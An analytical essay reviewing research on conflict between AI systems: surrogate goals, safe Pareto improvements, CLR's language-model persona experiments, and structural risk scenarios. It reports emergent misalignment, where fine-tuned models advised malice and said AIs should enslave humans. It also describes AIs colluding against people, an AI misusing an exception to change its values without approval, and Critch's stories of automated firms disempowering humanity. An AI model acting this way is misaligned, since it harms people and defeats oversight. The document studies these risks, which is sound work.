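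Very capable AIs might solve Fearon's first two problems. They could let others inspect copies of them, with only the information a bargain requires being passed on, or build a joint successor bound to the terms of a treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fight. An AI that stops to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. AIs might become able to start a war before they can design trustworthy successors. And a civilization of AIs might be so complex that nobody could work out how willing it was to fight without running simulations that take a great deal of computing power.

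Even AIs that reliably keep their commitments can make incompatible ones, because an AI sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton suggests adding fallback bargaining procedures. If two AIs' demands are incompatible, they move to a second procedure, and if their commitments about that procedure are also incompatible, they move to a third.

Some AIs might also be less averse to conflict than others. If training rewards an agent for outscoring its opponents rather than for its own score, the agent gains by giving up 1 point to make an opponent lose 3, and it may learn to value harming opponents as an end in itself. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that it would reject every settlement, but even mild spite leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war.

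Alignment might not be enough to prevent conflict, since an AI that wants to do what its overseers want could lock in a bad bargaining policy before they understood the consequences. Even if alignment failed, changes to training might make an AI less spiteful. The series tentatively recommends research on how aligned AIs should bargain and on where preferences such as spite come from. Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the real disagreement is about how likely and how large such conflicts are. The posts describe possible conflicts without estimating their likelihood or size, so they can't show that work on conflict deserves more effort than work on alignment.

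Two reviewers had already raised the question of priorities when they covered the 2020 agenda for a newsletter on alignment research. One welcomed the focus on cooperation as useful in many scenarios and for most values, but worried more about AIs that meet unfamiliar situations and resist correction. The other thought the agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks far outweigh extinction. For everyone else, this reviewer expected other technical safety research to achieve more, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed more likely and easier to address. This view is reasonable for someone who thinks the first powerful AIs will probably be misaligned, but less convincing for someone who expects several aligned AIs with rival owners, since a war between them could kill everyone without causing any s-risk.

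Research on conflict could also do harm. Clifton warned in the agenda that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective and more common. He also noted the view that Cold War strategists did damage by naively applying idealized models of rationality. In 2022 he added that slightly improving the ability to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect ability would eliminate some of the causes of conflict. AIs that are better at cooperating might also collude against people.

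### From bargaining theory to language models

In a review of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) work in 2023, Clifton still listed commitment races and safe Pareto improvements first among its research areas. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would have been without the change, no matter how the AIs would have bargained. The following year, Taylor proposed to identify properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks, design ways to measure them, and apply those measures to existing systems. CLR now labels that agenda "Superseded".

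According to the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke took the lead on empirical research. Under Taylor and Cook's *2025 Plans* (2025), most of CLR's research effort was to go to language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand. Taylor and Cook thought many promising ways to reduce s-risks relied on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community, and they wanted CLR to build a reputation with these groups.

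The larger of CLR's two current research streams is about the personas of language models, which are the characters a model can take on. CLR researchers helped discover "emergent misalignment" in 2025. After they and their collaborators trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models' answers on unrelated subjects included malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. Malicious AI particularly worries a group concerned with s-risks because it might cause suffering on purpose.

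CLR also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask for an unwanted trait during training and then remove the request. CLR describes a simple test in which the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Apparently, because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

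Some of this research is close to the 2022 recommendations. In work still unpublished at the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) investigated whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a decision to focus on malevolent personas.

The second stream, on safe Pareto improvements, got a new agenda in April 2026. It includes tests of whether language models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) acknowledges that "very limited capacity" is holding this work back. Of CLR's eight summer 2026 fellows, six worked on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements.

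The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still wants to prevent conflict between AIs, and it counts the 2020 agenda as an influence on its priorities, especially on safe Pareto improvements. But most of its published experiments on personas examine how one model behaves after training, which a researcher can study without modelling a second agent. Language models gave the group something to test, AI companies could use the results, and several people who might have continued the older work had left, so the shift doesn't show that the bargaining theory was wrong. It does suggest that the original programme, which ranged from the balance of power to decision theory, was too broad for such a small group. The shift also makes the link between malice and conflict more important. So far, CLR's experiments have provided much more evidence on how to keep a model from becoming malicious than on whether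 this would help it reach a settlement with a rival.

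## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

In its research on personas, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to stop AI systems from wanting to do harm. In a smaller research stream, CLR assumes that some systems will make threats anyway and that some of those threats will fail, and it looks for ways to make the failures harmless. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the basic idea in 2016 while working for the group. Tobias Baumann published and named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky came up with something similar independently.

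In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. This is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will target it with threats instead of what the agent really cares about. If the plan works, Bob threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, because she now finds the prospect of the sphere horrible, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she is still alive. Baumann thought this more realistic for AI systems than for people, who can hardly rewrite their own goals.

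Clifton put numbers on the idea in the 2020 agenda. The target's payoff comes first, and it reflects only what the target cared about before the change:

| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the target refuses 10% of threats. Without a surrogate goal, the target expects 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −5.5, and the threatener expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3. If the threatener switches to the surrogate goal, the target expects −4.5 and the threatener 4.31. The extra 0.01 comes from making the surrogate goal slightly easier to attack, and it gives the threatener a reason to switch. The scheme does not reduce the 4.5 that the target still expects to lose to extortion.

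### How a surrogate goal can fail

The threatener has to believe that the target has the surrogate goal. If Bob thinks the sphere is a ruse, he threatens Alice's life as before, and she is no better or worse off than without the surrogate goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, argues that the threatener may be hard to convince. We judge what agents care about largely by what they do, and an agent that never spends resources on preventing spheres doesn't seem to mind them. If it does spend some, it wastes them on a goal that was not supposed to interfere with its other goals. He hopes that developers can build AI systems whose goals are open to inspection. Clifton suggests a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show the target has the surrogate goal without showing how it will respond to a threat.

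The new goal must also not attract more threats. Suppose the law deters half of all would-be threateners from threatening Alice's life, but none from threatening to make a platinum sphere, which is legal. With the payoffs above, she expects to lose 5.5/2 = 2.75 per would-be threatener if she keeps her original goals and 4.5 if she adopts the new one, so she does better to keep them. Making threats less profitable is risky too, because threateners might punish her for the change by harming what she really cares about.

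Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal that leaves threats exactly as attractive as before, but threateners differ in how much they would lose by carrying out a threat, and each knows its own losses best. A threatener who would lose only 1.5 by carrying out the original threat expects 4.35 from making it and 4.31 from threatening the surrogate goal, so it would still make the original threat. The target could choose a surrogate goal that threateners would lose only 1.4 by attacking, but that would make threats more attractive to all the others. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this problem mathematically.

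Finally, the agent must remain as willing to concede as it was before. It may concede less often if it remembers that the sphere is harmless. If it refuses half of all threats against the surrogate goal, the threatener expects only 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.55 from each and goes back to threatening the true goal, where it expects 4.3.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that the modified agent wouldn't want to stay as it is. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she has the same reason to protect herself from sphere threats as she once had to protect herself from death threats, so she may adopt a second surrogate goal, and then a third. Clifton adds that each goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so a long chain could leave her much worse off. Baumann replies that Alice could commit to keeping her new goals, though he admits it isn't clear how.

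### Sending representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalize the idea to any game that people play through representatives, such as officials, contractors or AI systems. In their example, two countries have discovered oil in the desert between them. Each decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert:

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
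|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so the representatives will play in the top left corner. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The two parliaments trust their representatives to bargain well but can't predict what they will do.

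The parliaments can tell the representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. To the representatives, the bottom right corner now has the same payoffs as the top left corner had, so they should make demands or yield just as they would have before. The only change for the countries is that a war worth −3 to each becomes a quarrel worth 1. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise an army could invade an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such paired instructions can be a program equilibrium.

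Write Γ for the original game, Γˢ for the one the representatives receive, and Π(Γ) for whatever outcome they reach when they play Γ. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where *u* lists the original players' utilities and the inequality holds for each of them.

The parliaments could simply agree on 1 each, but a country that expects the other to yield expects 2 and would turn this down. It can accept the SPI, because it will still get 2 if the other does yield. If the representatives happen to play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The SPI then raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, but neither country needs to know this to see that the SPI can't leave it worse off.

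The example assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a representative who cares about the country and knows that a clash is now harmless might demand more, much as Alice might become braver about spheres. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine contracts that pay the representatives according to the new payoffs, which would help if money is what the representatives care about.

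Under these assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete. An efficient method for every case would therefore also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. But if the players can invent new options for their representatives and attach any achievable payoffs to them, a computer can find SPIs quickly.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows payments. In one of the paper's games of Chicken, every outcome is worth 6 to the two drivers together, except a crash, which is worth −18. The drivers play with tokens. If the tokens "crash", the drivers choose a harmless outcome and pay an outsider the difference of 24, which leaves each as badly off as a real crash would. They sell the outsider the right to this payment beforehand. In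 the equilibrium where each driver randomizes, a crash happens one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, about 0.67, and the drivers split the proceeds. Both drivers have the same incentives as before, and each gains a little money. The scheme assumes that the buyer can't influence the drivers and that the price doesn't affect what they expect of each other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. But the players could pay any amount with nothing lost in the transfer, which two hostile AIs might not be able to do.

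### Would a utility maximizer agree?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is better for everyone than the default, but a player might do even better with something else, such as an instruction to demand the desert whatever happens. Unlike the players in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, an expected-utility maximizer can put probabilities on what the representatives will do, and it may expect to gain by refusing the SPI.

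In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study when expected utility maximizers would accept a safe Pareto improvement. Their agents submit programs that can read each other, and a program can include a renegotiation clause. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but if the demands clash, each proposes that they fight for control without the device. If the proposals match, they do so. If either program lacks the clause, the outcome is the same as it would be without renegotiation.

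DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which every agent prefers to renegotiate and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and a crash gives each driver −10, so under these conditions neither driver would get less than −1. This rules out the crash payoff but doesn't guarantee the 0 that each driver would get if both swerved.

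To avoid rewarding aggression, each agent accepts only fallbacks that leave the other no better off than if the other had conceded completely. So neither agent gains by provoking a clash, since it could have done at least as well by conceding. Each agent also offers a set of such fallbacks, which makes it easier to find one that both accept.

The result assumes that an agent does not expect others who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder just because it is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the agent can withhold the fallback from anyone who does bargain harder, which removes the protection that made bargaining harder attractive. But others might treat every agent that uses SPIs as a soft bargainer without checking for this condition, and DiGiovanni counts this among the notable objections. He also says that one of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally,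 which invites exploitation, and that the fix looks simple but still needs checking.

The agents must also commit independently of each other, and each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The second requirement is hard to meet for neural networks, because inspecting their weights reveals little about what they would do. DiGiovanni hopes surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, because the other side would only need to verify that the goal had changed.

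SPIs can also lead agents to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. An agent that knows a failed bargain will do little harm might demand 60% where it would otherwise have demanded 50%. Others who foresee this have a reason to refuse the SPI. They could insist that the agent demand the same share whether or not they take part. But an agent could pass that test by always demanding 60%, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that they would refuse. A stricter test would rule this out, but researchers haven't settled whether it is necessary.

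### Surrogate goals for language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn that money instead. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The model should give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it normally gives in to the threat to spread rumours, and should be no more likely than before to give in to the pointless threat.

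The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model to answer threats to burn money (the surrogate threats) as it answers ordinary ones. A third used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The researchers also tried a version of this third method in which a fine-tuned model did the translating. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

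Fine-tuning matched the normal responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, where the surrogate goal should have no effect. The table shows roughly how far each method changed the models' probability of acting to save the money:

| Method | Change in probability |
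|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points at most |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10 |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because it changes the model's response only when it detects a surrogate threat. It worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable answers. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

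These models are old, and the researchers had to work to make them useful targets because some were inclined never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as readily as to real ones. More importantly, nobody played the threatener, so the experiment shows that a system can stay as willing to concede as before, but not whether a threatener would believe this or would make more threats. The models could also only give in or refuse. If a victim could respond to a smear campaign with its own advertisements, it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

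In the three-step method, the prompt that produces the decision doesn't mention burning money, so the system behaves as though it had a surrogate goal without having one. DiGiovanni accepts this in the agenda, since what matters to a threatener is how likely the target is to concede. The method might also help with credibility, because a few lines of code that pass messages between prompts are easier to inspect than a network's goals. The threatener would still have to trust the model to detect and translate the threat correctly.

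### CLR's plans and the remaining doubts

In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. Outside participants thought the ideas themselves needed more clarification, and wanted tests for behaviour that is clearly bad. DiGiovanni's agenda followed in April. CLR plans to test whether models make commitments that rule out SPIs, and whether they can recognize an SPI, suggest one when it would obviously help, and look for information before they commit. It will start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents.

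The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also wants to work out when agents would agree to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and to write a case for AI companies to keep the option of using SPIs open where this takes little effort. It is preparing to hand some of the theory to AI assistants. DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, so CLR is building a benchmark to show which tasks it can trust them with. In a notice for a four-week course in August, CLR put the work on SPIs at about two and a half full-time jobs. DiGiovanni has since posted plans for 2027. CLR says that these are provisional, and that it will keep consulting experts and may well change its priorities.

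One of the main criticisms, which Oesterheld and Conitzer raised themselves, is that parties may have to bargain over which SPI to use. If the two countries can choose what replaces war, an outcome worth 2 to one and 0 to the other is better for both than −3 each, and so is the reverse. Each country may hold out for the version that favours it, which puts them back in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made SPIs more common in their random games but also tended to make it harder to choose between SPIs, because the players can shift the gains from one to the other. The sets of fallbacks that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose partly address this problem because they protect both sides from the worst outcome, but they leave open how to divide any further gains.

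Early commitments could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal later, and a commitment race would encourage AIs to make such commitments hastily. The order may matter even without a race. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands still wants to avoid the threats those demands might provoke, so it has reason to keep them moderate. It has less reason to do so if it sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make those threats harmless.

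Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal, and later threats would still target its original values. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. A company might reasonably hesitate, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could try to use the same exception.

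DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. The case for working on them now therefore depends on how likely someone is to rule them out by mistake before then, and he doesn't give a numerical estimate.

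## What the cases share, and whether they address structural risk

Surrogate goals, bargaining rules and programs that read each other's code all assume more than one agent, so the people who studied them were not thinking only about a single AI. The critics' complaint about structural risk is harder to answer, because a theory can include several agents and still attribute all the danger to the behavior of one of them.

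### A test for structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one person or machine that should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also look at the incentives and surroundings that led to that step. They considered a risk structural if changing any one agent's behaviour would leave it about the same. They suggested that it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off an avalanche.

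Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians still argue about this. The trains worked as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped countries find each other's missile submarines. Even a country with only defensive aims might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI.

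Existing pressures can also make AI itself less safe. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

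The Uber case shows that the test is a matter of degree. One stubborn engineer could have left the brake on, so the crash passes the test only when treated as one of many crashes that the same pressures make likely at any company in that position. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post, warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, takes "structural" to mean that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. That definition would exclude the Uber crash if one blames the engineers.

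### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch applied this way of thinking to human extinction. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. It can be easier to talk the entire group out of the restaurant than just one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explains that roles and market structure account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

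In Critch's main story, competing companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. They give their workers generous retirement packages and sell goods very cheaply, so nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, they are too dependent on the firms to stop them. The firms eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

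Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, countries with loose regulations boom, while stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Humans die out in every version. He thinks it is probably necessary both to make sure that all the agents strongly prefer human survival and to reduce the pressure to compete.

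The story is only partly structural. If every firm's machines did what its shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why they would use up the shareholders' drinking water. Critch's firms have opaque objectives that emerged from training for productive business, which is an ordinary alignment failure repeated across many companies. Competition explains why nobody stops to fix it. One reviewer, who has everyone he mentors study the post, still doubted that real economies are as efficient as the story assumes, since big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Another thought that the biggest problems do come from agents and that the post distracts from them.

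### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops a version in which each AI can do exactly what its instructions require. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

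If AI does most of the work and also governs and fights, these constraints weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it used to disappear with them, and AIs could keep spreading it after they are gone.

Fixing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, limiting what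 AIs may own, and improving democratic procedures, but they admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

The labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation, which is some reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move into more complex ones, while AI may take those as well. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how fast the change would come or whether people would find new sources of leverage in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

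### Ways for several agents to fail

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. But many multi-agent failures are neither gradual nor a loss of human control. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and a large group of co-authors sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

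- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to act together. Hammond's group trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto optimal. In an experiment on managing shared resources such as fish and pasture, groups of the most advanced language models avoided collapse only 54% of the time.
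- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate when people want them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a market.

The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, and feedback loops. In the 2010 "flash crash", the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms made the crash worse by reacting to the same temporary imbalances, though they didn't cause it.

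Most of the early theory from MIRI and FRI falls under conflict. Critch's production web fits none of the three headings well. Collusion is the closest, but the firms in his story trade openly and break no agreement.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the interpretation of programs as institutions separately from the rest of the work on proofs because their subjects differ.

| Case | Agents | Main idealization | What each can see of the others | Feared failure | What the remedy changes |
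|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by proof | Two programs | Very long or unlimited proof searches | All of the code | Mutual defection or exploitation | The program |
| Programs as institutions | Two institutions | Staff follow the written rules | All operating procedures | Mutual defection without hostility | Each institution's rules |
| Cooperation by simulation | Two or more programs | Simulations indistinguishable from the real game | What the others do when run | Endless simulation or mutual defection | The program, and sometimes a shared source of random numbers |
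| Shared machine | Two principals and one machine | Exact, honest statements of beliefs and goals | Each other's beliefs | A race between separate machines | The setting, since one machine replaces two |
| Bargaining between maximizers | Usually two AIs | Explicit utility functions | Often the other's utilities | War or extortion | Mostly the AI's bargaining rule |
| Arms race | Several developers | One number each for capability and safety | Nobody's capability, their own, or everyone's | An unsafe AI finishes first | The setting, through treaties and less enmity |
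| The 2020 agenda on conflict | Two or more AIs and their overseers | Mostly rational players | Varies, and strength may be private | War or carried-out threats | Mostly the AI's design |
| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Usually two sides | Representatives who play equivalent games alike | The new goal or instructions | A carried-out threat | The agent's goal or instructions |

The cases involve only a few agents, each a single planner with fixed goals that can choose an entire strategy at once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) even defines its agents as formulas of arithmetic. The players are also usually the ones who suffer if things go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, are concerned with millions of workers, voters and managers, none of whom plans the outcome, and with harm to people who are no longer among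 the players.

The proposed remedies vary less than the dangers they address. Except in the arms race and shared machine cases, nearly all of them are instructions for the AI's designer. This makes sense for researchers who expected to influence the people building AI but had no say over treaties or markets.

### Applying the test

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. If two programs always defect, replacing one with FairBot changes nothing, because FairBot defects against a defector and each still gets 1. Both programs have to change to improve the outcome. The same is true of two institutions that follow the CUPOD rule, which cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. They defect against each other, and if only one switches to DUPOC, it exploits the other. Critch and colleagues also wrote partly for policymakers who design rules for governing AI, so this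 work is closer to structural risk than one might expect from its logic. But it leaves out the voters, budgets and rivalries that shaped each institution's rules.

The arms race that Tomasik worried about is more clearly a structural risk. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, changing the conditions that all the teams face can reduce the danger far more than one team's caution does. When five teams all cut their safety to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team takes every precaution while the other four carry on as before, the careful team wins only about 3% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 58%. If enmity between all the teams fell from 1 to 0.4, every team would choose complete safety and the chance of disaster would be zero.

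Bargaining between maximizers meets the test for structural risk less well than the production web, where no single firm can remove the danger. In Chicken, either driver can prevent the crash by swerving. In Kokotajlo's story of two AIs that go to war over different ideas of fairness, either could have prevented the war by accepting the other's idea. The danger comes from the AIs' goals and strategies, and a better design for one of them would remove it.

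Critch's own criterion gives a less clear answer, because it concerns who fills a role, not how they behave in it. A replacement driver who also wants to win has the same reason to throw the steering wheel out of the window. A commitment race is therefore agent-agnostic in one respect, even though either party could end it.

### Are war and racing structural in themselves?

Someone could go further and argue that all conflict between rational agents is structural, since it comes from their incentives and not from malice or malfunction. Critch lends this some support by counting wars and economies as the obvious kinds of agent-agnostic process, and races to cut safety as another example. In one of his stories, two countries deter each other by threatening annihilation, and a faulty warning system starts a war that kills everyone. It makes no difference whether a machine retaliates automatically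 or a person does so under standing orders. Better sensors would help, and so would a way for the countries to stop relying on threats.

Historians have blamed the First World War on Germany's fear of Russia's growing power, as well as on the railways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that war might have been avoided if Russia could have credibly promised not to expand its influence. This is the commitment problem that Clifton took from Fearon and put near the centre of the 2020 agenda. It explains how two governments that don't want to fight can end up at war, which is the kind of explanation Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for.

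This argument is right about the causes of conflict, and CLR did not ignore structure. But a theory of conflict doesn't cover structural risk in general, because some structural harms get worse when the agents cooperate well. In the fastest of Critch's stories, three automated organizations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a war, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. The bargaining succeeds, in that they lose no resources to fighting and carry out no threats. Humanity still dies out, because people had nothing left to offer or withhold and so had no part in the deal.

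Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose that bargaining position. The early theory takes each party's position as given, so it predicts what a party with a weak disagreement point will get but doesn't explain how ordinary taxpayers might come to have one.

### What this does to the charge of neglect

The cases refute the claim that thinking of AI as a utility maximizer prevents people from thinking about several agents. Such counterexamples are unsurprising, because expected utility theory and game theory share mathematics.

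Some evidence for the reply also comes from outside the multi-agent theory. Critch lists Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, about how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, among the earlier successes in this kind of thinking. Kulveit and colleagues trace part of their idea to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that evolution might erode human values over a long period. In 2014 Bostrom imagined a civilization that keeps growing after its last conscious inhabitants have gone. So Yudkowsky and Bostrom, two of the people most closely associated with the idea of a lone superintelligence, had also thought about harm that nobody intends.

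The two groups' early lists of research topics suggest that such work wasn't central, and the cases don't show otherwise. As late as 2021, Critch worried that few researchers thought in technical terms about both existential risk and agent-agnostic processes. His concern carries more weight than an outsider's would because he had worked at MIRI and knew its research on cooperation well.

Later citations suggest where the early theory was useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, to which Clifton, Oesterheld and Kulveit contributed, draws on cooperation by proof, commitment races and safe Pareto improvements, although it notes that mutual transparency between programs has yet to find practical applications. But the long reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* includes nothing on program games, bargaining between AIs or surrogate goals. Its main links to this research are Bostrom's books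 and papers and Critch's later work on society-wide risks, including ARCHES, whose co-author David Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The missing citations are weak evidence, since the economics of automation was more relevant to the paper's argument, but they fit the view that the early theory had little to offer on slow economic and political change.

*Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also discusses failures in how agents interact and failures in governance practices under different headings.

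How serious the gap was depends on a forecast that researchers still dispute. If the reviewer who called Critch's post a distraction is right, the early groups missed little by concentrating on agents. Critch, however, estimated in 2024 a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, a figure that Kulveit and colleagues quote.
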